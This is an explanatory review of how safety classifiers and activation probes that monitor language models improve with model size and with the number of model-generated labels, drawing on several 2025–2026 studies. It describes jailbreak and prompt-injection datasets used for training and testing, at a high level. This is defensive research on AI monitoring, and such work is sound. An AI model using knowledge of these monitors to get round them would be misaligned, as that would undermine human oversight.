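# Scaling of Safety Classifiers Trained on Model-Generated Labels

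## What is a safety classifier, and how does a model label its training data?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, or the internal state of another model, as harmful or harmless. Chatbot companies run these classifiers alongside the main language model. The classifier receives the user's request, the chatbot's reply, or both. If its score passes a threshold, the service refuses, cuts the reply short, or sends the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

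Classifiers learn from labelled examples. Real examples are scarce for the harms developers most want to catch, so many of the labels now come from another language model. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to ask a language model to write the labelled conversations. The model that supplies the labels is called the labeller, and the classifier that trains on them is called the student.

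A developer can try to improve the student by collecting more labels or by building it on a larger language model. Researchers have recently started to fit curves to measurements of how much each change helps. The quality of the labels limits how informative these curves are, since the student may learn the labeller's mistakes.

### Fine-tuned language models and probes

One kind of safety classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these, built at Anthropic. The input classifier reads the user's whole message inside a template that describes the task, and gives its verdict by predicting the next word. The output classifier has an extra linear layer that produces a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the chatbot's reply, so the service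 can stop a reply partway through.

The other kind is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimated that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so every new model needs a new probe.

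Probes and fine-tuned classifiers can also work together. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of both scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other studies that use a probe as a low-compute first stage before a language-model classifier.

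Let N be the parameter count, in billions, of the underlying language model. For a fine-tuned classifier, that model is the classifier itself, so each check takes more compute as N grows. For a probe, it is the model the probe monitors, whose size the developer has usually chosen for other reasons.

### Measuring mistakes

Suppose that a classifier gives the following (invented) scores to four harmful and four harmless requests.

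| Harmful request | Score | Harmless request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | E | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | F | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | G | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | H | 0.1 |

If the service blocks everything that scores above 0.5, it blocks E, which is harmless, and lets through D, which is harmful. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that the classifier flags, is 25%. The miss rate, the share of harmful examples that it fails to flag, is also 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lets E through but also lets C through, so the false-positive rate drops to zero and the miss rate rises to 50%.

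AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The requests in the table form 16 harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use one minus AUROC, which they call probe error and which is 0.19 in this example.

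AUROC is convenient for comparing classifiers, but a real service runs at one threshold, usually one that blocks very few harmless users. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. At such a threshold, two classifiers with the same AUROC may miss very different shares of harmful requests. The threshold matters a great deal in practice. The first prototype of Sharma and colleagues, which they tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while a later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

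### Power laws and floors

Most of the curves in this field combine two simple shapes. One is the power law, error = A × N^(−α), where A and α are constants that the researcher fits to the data. If A = 0.20, α = 0.5 and N is the model's size in billions of parameters, then models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters have errors of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. Quadrupling the size always halves the error, and the four points lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

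A classifier's floor is the error it approaches as labels are added while the model stays fixed. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter model has a floor of 0.10 and an error of 0.40 at 100 labels, and that each tenfold increase in the number of labels, D, halves the distance to the floor. The errors at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels are then 0.40, 0.25, 0.175 and about 0.14. Someone who fitted a power law without a floor to only the first two points would predict an error just under 0.10 at 100,000 labels, which this model cannot reach with any number of labels.

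Wu and Wei fit both shapes to probes. The error falls towards a floor as D grows, and the floor falls as a power law in N.

### Four sources of labels

The error in such a curve means different things depending on who or what decided the right answers. There are four possibilities, and each can go wrong in a different way.

A constructed label comes from a rule or a table lookup, not a model's judgement. Wu and Wei built the dataset *Truth* by taking facts from Wikidata5M, a large public table of facts, and replacing the right answer with a wrong one that is true of another subject. Such labels are easy to produce and mostly correct, but the rule can leave clues to the label in the text. In two kinds of fact in the *Truth* test set, those about given names and subclasses, some answers could be guessed from spelling alone, and a classifier given one statement at a time reached AUROCs of 0.85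 and 0.61 on them.

Human labels come from people who read the example. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons why annotators disagree. Some misread the task, for instance by judging the whole exchange when the instructions ask only about the reply. Some face an ambiguous policy, such as a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it, and some hold different values. Majority voting, the usual remedy, does not distinguish between these causes.

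A judged label is one that a model gives after reading an existing example. Oesterling and colleagues apply the same analysis to language models as annotators, and they caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. A crowd of annotators also makes scattered mistakes, whereas a single model that interprets the policy oddly will do so on every example of the same kind. This produces systematic label errors, which a student can learn because they recur on a recognisable type of example. Random label errors have no such pattern, since nothing about an example except its true class helps predict them.

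When a model writes examples to order, each label comes from the instruction. If the instruction was "write a harmful request", the label is "harmful", whatever the model wrote. For their *General harm* dataset, Wu and Wei had Claude turn requests from public collections into pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless one in nearly the same words. A separate label check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs, reasoning that a harmful request with a noun swapped is still harmful. Claude's writing habits also made some words more common in one kind of request than the other. Among some 520,000 pairs, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, while "own" appeared only in the harmless request in 14,815 more pairs than the reverse. Editing roughly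 halved both imbalances.

Wu and Wei provide the most detailed measurements of scaling, so the origin of their labels matters for any conclusion drawn from those measurements. Models labeled only part of their data.

| Dataset of Wu and Wei | What fixes the label | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| *Truth* | Lookup in a table of facts | Constructed |
| *Sycophancy* (an assistant agrees with a user's claim) | The same lookup: is the claim false? | Constructed |
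| *Policy violation* | Human votes, categories listed in the source dataset and, for about 5% of examples, a jury of language models | Mixed |
| *General harm* | Which twin Claude wrote as the harmful one | Written to order |
| *Jailbreak* and *Prompt injection* | The same kind of pairs inside a manipulative prompt or an untrusted document | Written to order |

Developers check model-generated labels in several ways. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a vote among several language models, which removes an example when the models confidently contradict its label. This catches gross errors, but it probably also removes difficult examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the models are most likely to disagree with the label. Other teams ask people to check a sample. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two annotators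 reviewed 128 training examples and agreed with 100% and 99.2% of the labels. This is somewhat reassuring, but even a sample of 128 with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of a little over 2%, or about 2,000 wrong labels in a training set of 100,000.

### Writing examples to order: Constitutional Classifiers

The pipeline of Sharma and colleagues begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe which content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and which to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Their chemical-weapons constitution also allows plainly harmful requests from other fields, such as making a fake ID, because the classifier is meant to block only chemical-weapons content. "Harmless" in the training data therefore means "outside the content to block", and a person who did not know the rules would label many of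 the examples differently.

A language model then writes requests that cover all the categories. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write both the requests and harmful and harmless replies to them. This model still sometimes refuses, and a refusal labeled as a harmful reply would be mislabeled, so they prompt another language model to filter the refusals out.

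Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the surrounding instructions, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Each altered copy keeps the label of its original. This avoids labelling every copy, but the label may be wrong if the alteration changes the meaning.

Sharma and colleagues can also prompt a model to invent new attacks. These examples improved the prototype classifiers, but the researchers left such examples out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign ones came too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier. This failure is typical of labels taken from the instruction used to generate the text, since a model asked for a benign example may write a borderline one.

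Sharma and colleagues add pools of ordinary harmless text to these examples, which they collected from contractors, not users. When they kept the pool fixed and added the examples written from the harmless rules, robustness improved by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learns from those examples where the boundary between harmless and harmful text lies.

The last step is to train the output classifier to predict, after each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. The training loss sums the classifier's errors over all token positions. Early in training, the loss uses each position's own score. Later it shifts to the highest score so far, which matches real use because a service can't reverse its decision to stop a reply. Each reply has only one label, so even the harmless opening sentence of a harmful reply is labeled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues address this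 in their probes by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm.

To train those probes, Cunningham and colleagues took the examples from the pipeline and replaced their yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a fine-tuned classifier. Each label then reflected the classifier's judgment of the text rather than what a model had been asked to write. The original labels worked about equally well.

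### Judging existing examples: DT-Guard

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with 1,918,565 examples from existing safety datasets, whose labels followed different definitions and categories. A language model, GLM-5.1, then annotated every example with its reasoning, the apparent intent, the type of risk and a verdict of safe, unsafe or borderline.

Liu and colleagues then compare the new verdict with the old label and keep the example if the two match. If they differ, GLM-5.1 judges the example three more times. If all three runs support the new label, the case goes to human experts, who either confirm the change or discard the example. If the runs split two to one, the example is labeled "borderline". This process left 1,121,574 examples, 58% of the original pool. After balancing the classes and types of risk, Liu and colleagues trained on 811,897.

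The procedure reserves scarce expert time for the cases where it is most useful, those in which GLM-5.1 confidently contradicts the old label. Experts don't review examples on which the two agree, so any mistake they share enters the training set. Running the same model three more times tests only its consistency. This can catch labels that vary at random, but a model that mislabels a certain kind of request will probably do so in all three runs. The "borderline" class also depends on consistency, since it collects the cases on which GLM-5.1's labels vary, and these need not be the cases that people find hard.

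### Three meanings of "error"

Once a model supplies the labels, "the classifier has an error of 5%" may refer to three different quantities, and reports often merge them.

One measure is disagreement with the labeller, which is how often the student and the labeller judge the same example differently. This measures how well the student copies the labeller, so a student that copied every judgement, including the mistakes, would score zero.

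Another measure is error on a test set made the same way as the training set. Each of Wu and Wei's datasets has 36,000 such test examples, none of which appear in training. A low error on them shows that the probe has learned something that carries over to new examples made the same way. That may include the writer's habits, such as frequent use of "never" in harmful requests. This error also differs from disagreement with the labeller, because a model that reads a text afresh may reject the label the text was written to fit.

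The third is error against careful human judgement, which is what most readers assume the number means. It is the most expensive to measure, and many studies settle for something in between. For two of the three concepts that Checkervarty tested, two language models had to agree with the label each test example was constructed to have, and people then checked 30–40% of the examples by hand.

How often a student model disagrees with its labeller does not determine its error rate against human judgement. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), a paper from outside safety, studies probes that predict whether a language model will solve a mathematics problem. GPT-4o mini labelled the training data and people labelled the 1,000 test examples. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the human labels on 90.9% to 94.8% of them, depending on the problem collection. If a labeller is wrong on 8 examples in 100 and its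 student disagrees with it on 5, then with two possible labels the student's error against human judgement could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. It is 3% if all five disagreements correct the labeller's mistakes, and 13% if all five replace correct labels with wrong ones.

Human annotators also disagree with one another. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied the same written policy to replies from nine sets of attacks and ordinary instructions. Their average agreement was 0.786 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the hardest set, where the attacks take the form of puzzles, agreement fell to 0.475, and the annotators were unanimous on only 64 of 100 replies. On such material, a difference of a few points between two classifiers may depend more on who labelled the replies than on the classifiers.

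## How does error fall as the underlying model grows?

To isolate the effect of model size, a researcher has to train the same kind of classifier with the same labels on models that differ in little except size. Wu and Wei did this for probes on 20 language models from five families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. The largest family, Qwen2.5, has seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The others are Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 (four sizes each), Ministral-3 (three) and OLMo-3 (two). All 20 are base models, which their developers have not trained to behave as assistants.

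Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on every model. The last-token probe uses the activations of a single layer at the last token of the text. The all-layer probe, designed by Cunningham and colleagues, scores each token from the activations of every layer, smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest as the score for the text. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. Wu and Wei trained each probe on ten training set sizes, from 32 to one million labels, and averaged each result over three runs with different random draws of training examples.

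### Six datasets of paired examples

Most public safety datasets were too easy to show how error falls as the model grows. Wu and Wei tested 14 of them with a classifier that only counts words, and it reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. With 32 labels, the all-layer probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of the 14. When a probe is already nearly perfect, a larger model can remove almost no error. The datasets were also small, and all had fewer than 100,000 training examples.

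The six datasets, the largest with a million labels or more, consist of pairs that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In *Truth*, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. *Sycophancy* turns such statements into claims by a user, phrased in ten ways from a hesitant guess to an appeal to authority, and the assistant agrees with the claim whether or not it is true. *Policy violation* shows the same content twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't, so a probe that only detects harmful content can't tell the two apart.

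The other three datasets use the pairs Claude wrote. *General harm* presents each request on its own. *Jailbreak* puts both requests of a pair inside the same public jailbreak prompt, or disguises both with the same simple encoding, such as replacing letters with digits. *Prompt injection* hides them in material an AI agent might read while working, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. In the last two datasets, the label depends only on the request inside. A harmless request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt counts as harmless, so the results do not show how well a probe detects the attack itself.

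### A power law in model size

With a million labels, each probe's error is close to its minimum. On *Truth*, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest.

Wu and Wei describe this fall with the power law

E(N) = A × N^(−α),

where E(N) is the floor of a model with N billion parameters. They found the two constants by fitting a straight line to the seven points on logarithmic axes. The fit gives A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86, so each doubling removes about 14% of the error that remains.

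The formula gives an error of 0.17 for the smallest model and 0.058 for the largest, close to the measured 0.18 and 0.056. All seven models are within 0.012 of the formula's values. However, error falls less regularly from one size to the next. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters both have higher error than the formula gives, and in one pair of neighbouring sizes the larger model had slightly higher error.

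Each doubling of the parameter count removes a share of the remaining error, so the absolute gains shrink as models grow. Going from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters lowers the predicted error by 0.024, while going from 36 to 72 billion lowers it by only 0.009. Halving the error takes about 25 times as many parameters. Moving to the next model size up will therefore usually not make a probe much better on *Truth*.

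According to the formula, the error keeps falling towards zero as models grow. Wu and Wei also fitted two other formulas that allow the error to level off above zero, and the best-fitting level was zero on five of the six datasets and never more than 0.002. The evidence covers only models up to 72 billion parameters, and the error may level off for larger models. For example, if the test labels contain random errors, even a perfect probe will have a measured error above zero.

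### The slope depends on the task more than on the source of the labels

The table gives the constants for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 for each of the six datasets. The last column is the error that the fitted formula gives for the largest model.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | A | α | Error after each doubling is multiplied by | Fitted error at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
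| *General harm* | Written to order by Claude | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 0.009 |
| *Sycophancy* | Constructed from a table of facts | 0.115 | 0.411 | 0.75 | 0.020 |
| *Truth* | Constructed from a table of facts | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.058 |
| *Jailbreak* | Written to order by Claude | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.87 | 0.071 |
| *Prompt injection* | Written to order by Claude | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 0.041 |
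| *Policy violation* | Human votes, listed categories and a jury of language models | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.89 | 0.064 |

The slope α varies across the three written-to-order datasets, although Claude wrote the requests in all of them. It is 0.41 for *General harm*, about as steep as for *Sycophancy*, whose labels are constructed. For *Jailbreak* and *Prompt injection*, where the requests sit inside other text, it is about 0.2, similar to *Truth*. The slopes of the two constructed datasets also differ by a factor of two, although both datasets come from the same table of facts. What the probe has to detect seems to matter more for the slope than who or what supplied the labels, but with only six datasets this is suggestive at best.

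Some of these differences have plausible explanations. In *Jailbreak*, the model has to find a request inside a long and distracting prompt, and in one in five examples it also has to decode it. In *Sycophancy*, Wu and Wei kept only facts that a very small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had judged correctly, because agreeing with a false claim isn't really sycophantic if the model hasn't learned that the claim is false. *Truth* has no such filter and includes many obscure people and places. A probe can hardly detect a false statement if the language model never learned the fact, which probably keeps the error on *Truth* high even for large models.

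*Policy violation* has the flattest slope on Qwen2.5, and its points are the most scattered around the line. Wu and Wei suggest that the scatter may come from its mixed labels, which are probably noisier than the others. Noisy test labels could also flatten the slope, since they add errors that a larger model does not remove. But the slope could also be flat because this task, unlike the others, requires the probe to match content to a written rule. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

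The very low error on *General harm* should be read with some caution. The model that checked the labels flagged about 5% of the pairs, mostly because the "harmful" request was mild or unclear. If the test set has the same share of such requests and a probe scores them like ordinary harmless ones, each would rank below a random harmless request about half the time, and these requests alone would produce an error of roughly 0.025. The fitted error for the largest model is 0.009, and no model's measured error is more than 0.012 from the line. The probe must therefore give fairly high scores to many of the requests that the checking model did not consider harmful. The checking model may have been too lenient, or the probe may pick up Claude's writing habits, which larger models may represent more clearly. Claude also wrote the test requests, so a falling error on them is compatible with both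 explanations.

### Differences between model families

The slope also depends on the model family. The next table shows the results on *Truth* with the all-layer probe. Its last column uses each family's fitted line to compare the families at 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest model divided by smallest | α | Error after each doubling is multiplied by | Fitted error at 8 billion |
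|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 0.086 |

At 8 billion parameters, the family with the highest error has nearly twice the error of the family with the lowest. According to the fitted lines, a Qwen2.5 model would need about 78 billion parameters to match a Qwen3.5 model with 8 billion. Choosing a different family can thus reduce error as much as a tenfold increase in size. A curve fitted to one family is therefore of little use for predicting the level of error in another.

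The slopes in this table are less certain than three decimal places suggest. Wu and Wei tested how much α depends on the range of sizes by refitting the formula to every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. The values ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 in fits to two sizes, from 0.10 to 0.28 with three, and from 0.17 to 0.25 with four. The slope settled once the largest model in the run was about ten times the size of the smallest. By this standard, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 cover too narrow a range to show that their slopes really differ from that of Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any Qwen2.5 run with a similar range, so their difference from Qwen2.5 is probably real.

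The evidence that error falls with model size is much stronger than the evidence for how fast it falls. Wu and Wei fitted the formula separately to all 30 combinations of dataset and family, and error fell with size in every one for both kinds of probe. For the all-layer probe, α ranged from 0.04, for *Policy violation* on Gemma-4, to 0.63. At an α of 0.04, doubling the model's size removes less than 3% of the error. The last-token probe's error usually falls faster. On *Truth* with Qwen2.5, each doubling multiplies its error by 0.82, compared with 0.86 for the all-layer probe. This simpler probe does considerably worse than the all-layer probe on the smallest model but nearly matches it on the largest.

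### What a larger model contributes

Larger models have more layers and more activations per layer, so their probes have more weights. The all-layer probe grows from 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 655,360 on the largest. The falling error might therefore come from the bigger probe rather than from what the language model has learned.

Wu and Wei ran two checks on whether larger models do better because their probes read more layers or have more weights. They first compared three pairs of models that have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which both have 28 layers. On average over the six datasets, the error of the all-layer probe fell by about 30% from the smaller to the larger model, in line with the size law. They then replaced the last-token probe with small neural networks, which have many more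 weights, on the same activations. With a million labels, this left the AUROC practically unchanged, so most of the gain from larger models must come from the activations themselves.

The activations of a model of fixed size also improve with longer training. Wu and Wei used *Truth* to train last-token probes on copies of OLMo-3 that its developers had saved during training and published. For the 7B model, the error was 0.286 early in training, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. For the 32B model, it was 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released model. The 7B model after two stages therefore did about as well as the 32B model after one. N is partly a proxy for everything else that makes a language model more capable, and Wu and Wei suggest that a fuller law would also include the length of training.

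The scaling law was fitted to base models, but services run assistant models. Training a model to be an assistant usually lowers the error. Wu and Wei tested the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models with the last-token probe and 100,000 labels, and the errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those of the base models. The slope hardly changed, at 0.30 compared with 0.27. A team that used the base-model curve for its assistant would therefore get the trend about right but overestimate the error. Two newer assistant models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, were exceptions, with errors slightly above the base-model line.

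It is unclear what N should be for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Its probe error on *Truth* was 0.044, while the line for the Qwen3.5 family gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. The model therefore behaves like an ordinary model of intermediate size, closer to 35 billion than to 3 billion on a logarithmic scale.

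### Fine-tuned classifiers on fixed data

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series as input and output classifiers, using the same training settings and amount of data for each. The labels came from their constitution-based pipeline, so most of the harmful examples were written to fit a requested label. They measured the share of jailbreak attempts that each classifier detected while its false-positive rate stayed within fixed limits.

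Detection rose consistently with model size. The test included 5,681 attacks that used tricks absent from the training data, some of them designed to get past classifiers. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so the benefit of size extended beyond examples that closely resembled the training data.

Sharma and colleagues did not fit a law to their five points, so there is no α to compare with the probes' values. They also measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate instead of AUROC, but this difference probably matters little, because Wu and Wei's formulas fit about as closely when they refitted them to the miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Both experiments found the same trend, but only the probe experiment supports a numerical prediction.

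Even so, Sharma and colleagues moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had used for their prototype, to the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku for their later classifiers. At the same time, they wrote more rules about harmless content, altered the training examples in more ways and reset the thresholds. On a sample of attacks written against the prototype, the later system let fewer through. It also refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, far less than the prototype did. The comparison favors the later system, because the attackers had not been trying to defeat it. Still, it suggests that better data and thresholds can more than make up for a less powerful model.

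### Guard models that gain little from size

Two other studies seem to contradict the size law. Both test guard models, which are fine-tuned safety classifiers that developers release for others to use. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 such models and services on more than 100,000 examples from eight areas, including finance, law and social media. Language models wrote the examples. Each of about a thousand safety rules, taken from real policies, had one prompt for text that breaks the rule and another for a safe version on the same topic.

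The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags). Average F1 fell from 0.485 with 1 billion parameters to 0.423 with 8 billion for Meta's Llama Guard 3, and from 0.774 with 3 billion to 0.749 with 5 billion for IBM's Granite Guardian. Kang and colleagues conclude that size alone does not guarantee better moderation, and that small models with comprehensive training data may be more efficient.

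The Llama Guard result is weaker than it looks. Half of the test examples are harmful, so a classifier that flags examples at random has a precision of about 0.50. The published F1 and recall of the smaller model imply a precision of between 0.48 and 0.50 in each of the 12 subject areas, so it did no better than guessing. The larger model had a precision of about 0.8 on social media and 0.98 on cybersecurity, so it could clearly tell harmful from harmless text in those areas. In several others it flagged very little, and in code generation it caught under 8% of the harmful examples. Flagging so little lowers F1 sharply, but a classifier can get a high F1 without telling harmful from harmless text. One that flagged every example would score 0.667, well above both versions of Llama Guard.

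The two versions of Granite Guardian both do much better than guessing, but they seem to differ in how readily they flag text. The smaller one had higher recall in all 12 areas, while the larger one had higher precision in 11. A different threshold might shrink or reverse the gap in F1. AUROC would avoid this problem, but Kang and colleagues could not use such a measure for every system because several commercial services give only a verdict without a score. The two models are also close in size. With the slope Wu and Wei found for *Truth* on Qwen2.5, going from 3 to 5 billion parameters would lower the error by only about 10%, and a modest difference in training data could easily hide that.

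Kang and colleagues left a third pair, Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma models, out of the comparison because both performed poorly. The larger model had a higher F1 in all 12 areas. With that pair included, the released models show no consistent relation between size and performance.

The results of Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, are harder to explain away, because every model size was trained on the same examples. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in several formats: the original user requests and replies, conversations, records of an AI agent using tools, and records of several agents working together. A language model wrote the last three formats, which make up more than 80% of the roughly 8,500 training examples. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on all the examples and tested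 them on three benchmarks. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100.

| Size of guard model | ATBench (records of agents) | PolicyGuardBench (agents and a given policy) | DynaBench (conversations and a given policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| 4 billion | 67.05 | 65.80 | 74.74 |
| 8 billion | 66.82 | 65.80 | 75.00 |

A thirteenfold increase in size raised F1 by about one point on PolicyGuardBench and by less than half a point on the other two. The *Truth* slope would imply a 43% reduction in error, which should have been visible even though F1 and probe error are different measures.

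### Why the results disagree

Differences in training data explain part of the conflict. Two released guard models with the same name may differ in training examples, starting model and thresholds, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The large gaps between families in the probe experiment, and the gains Sharma and colleagues made with a cheaper model, show that such differences can outweigh a severalfold change in size. They probably account for much of what Kang and colleagues observed, but not for the flat results of Pham and colleagues, who used the same examples throughout.

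Pham and colleagues, however, tested their models on benchmarks deliberately unlike the training data, and there relevant training examples helped far more than additional parameters. ATBench records agents' actions in a format the guard models had not seen. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each example comes with a policy, and the model must judge whether the behaviour breaks it. The training data contained no such policies. Adding examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set raised the smallest model's F1 on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, over five times the gain from using the larger models. Removing the records of single agents from the training data lowered the smallest model's F1 on ATBench by about four points.

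Error can still fall with model size when the test is unfamiliar. *Truth* tests probes on different kinds of fact from those in the training set, so a probe may learn from statements about birthplaces and be tested on statements about marriages, yet its error still falls with size. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues also improved with size on unfamiliar attacks. In both cases the examples are new, but the classifier is still judging what it was trained to judge, such as whether a statement is false or whether a text contains forbidden information about chemical weapons. In the policy benchmarks, the judgement itself changes because the policy supplied with each example defines what counts as a violation. A larger model may be better at recognising a familiar kind of harm in a new form without being better at applying a rule it wasn't trained to apply. This explanation fits the policy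 benchmarks better than ATBench, where the main change is in format and size still made almost no difference.

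## How does error fall as labels are added?

The size law describes probes trained on a million labels, far more than most teams will have for a new kind of harm. With fewer labels, a probe's error is above its language model's floor. Wu and Wei estimated how far above by fitting a second formula, the label law, to results from training sets of 32 to one million labels.

### From guessing to the floor

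The law comes from 70 measurements of the all-layer probe on *Truth*, covering seven Qwen2.5 models at ten training set sizes each. With very few labels, every probe has an error near 0.5, the same as guessing. With many labels, the error levels off near the floor E(N) given by the size law, and it does so with fewer labels on larger models.

The most that labels can remove is therefore the distance between 0.5 and the floor. At any number of labels D, the error is the floor plus whatever part of that distance the probe has not yet covered:

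E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × uncovered share.

Wu and Wei chose one of several standard learning-curve formulas for the uncovered share, D₀/(D₀ + D), where D is the number of labels. The share is 1 with no labels and falls to one half with D₀ labels. Covering 90% of the distance takes 9 times D₀ labels, and covering 99% takes 99 times D₀.

Each model could have its own half-way point, but on Qwen2.5 these points fall roughly with the square root of model size. Wu and Wei therefore replaced D₀ with B/√N, where B is a single constant for all sizes. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √N gives the label law:

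E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N).

B is the half-way point of a model with one billion parameters. On *Truth* with Qwen2.5, B is 3,427, and the size law has A = 0.147 and α = 0.216.

The Qwen2.5 model called "7B" has 7.62 billion parameters. Its floor is 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216), or 0.095, which leaves a distance of 0.405 to cover. If its probe is trained on 10,000 labels, D√N is about 10,000 × 2.76, or 27,600, and the uncovered share is 3,427/(3,427 + 27,600), or 11%. The predicted error is then 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or about 0.14. The same calculation for other numbers of labels gives the following curve.

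| Labels | Uncovered share | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.095 |

Error falls by more than half as the number of labels grows from 1,000 to 10,000. It barely falls between 100,000 and a million, although that step adds a hundred times as many labels.

The prediction is somewhat optimistic for this model. Its measured error is between 0.15 and 0.20 at 10,000 labels and stays above 0.10 even with a million. Over all 70 measurements, the root-mean-square gap between the law and the data is 0.030, and the largest gap is 0.115. The fit is closer on the other four families, with root-mean-square gaps of 0.015 to 0.021. A team can therefore use the law to judge whether it needs a thousand labels or a hundred thousand, but not whether it needs 10,000 or 15,000.

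### The half-way point

The next table compares the half-way points Wu and Wei fitted to each model separately with those that follow from the shared constant B.

| Parameters (billions) | Half-way point fitted to this model | Half-way point from B/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 8,177 | 4,900 |
| 1.54 | 2,036 | 2,760 |
| 3.09 | 975 | 1,950 |
| 7.62 | 2,132 | 1,240 |
| 14.77 | 846 | 890 |
| 32.76 | 1,356 | 600 |
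| 72.71 | 243 | 400 |

The separately fitted values fall from about 8,200 labels to about 240 as model size increases, except that the models with 7.62 and 32.76 billion parameters each need more labels than the next smaller model. These two models also have higher floors than the size law predicts, so their activations seem less useful for this task than their size would suggest.

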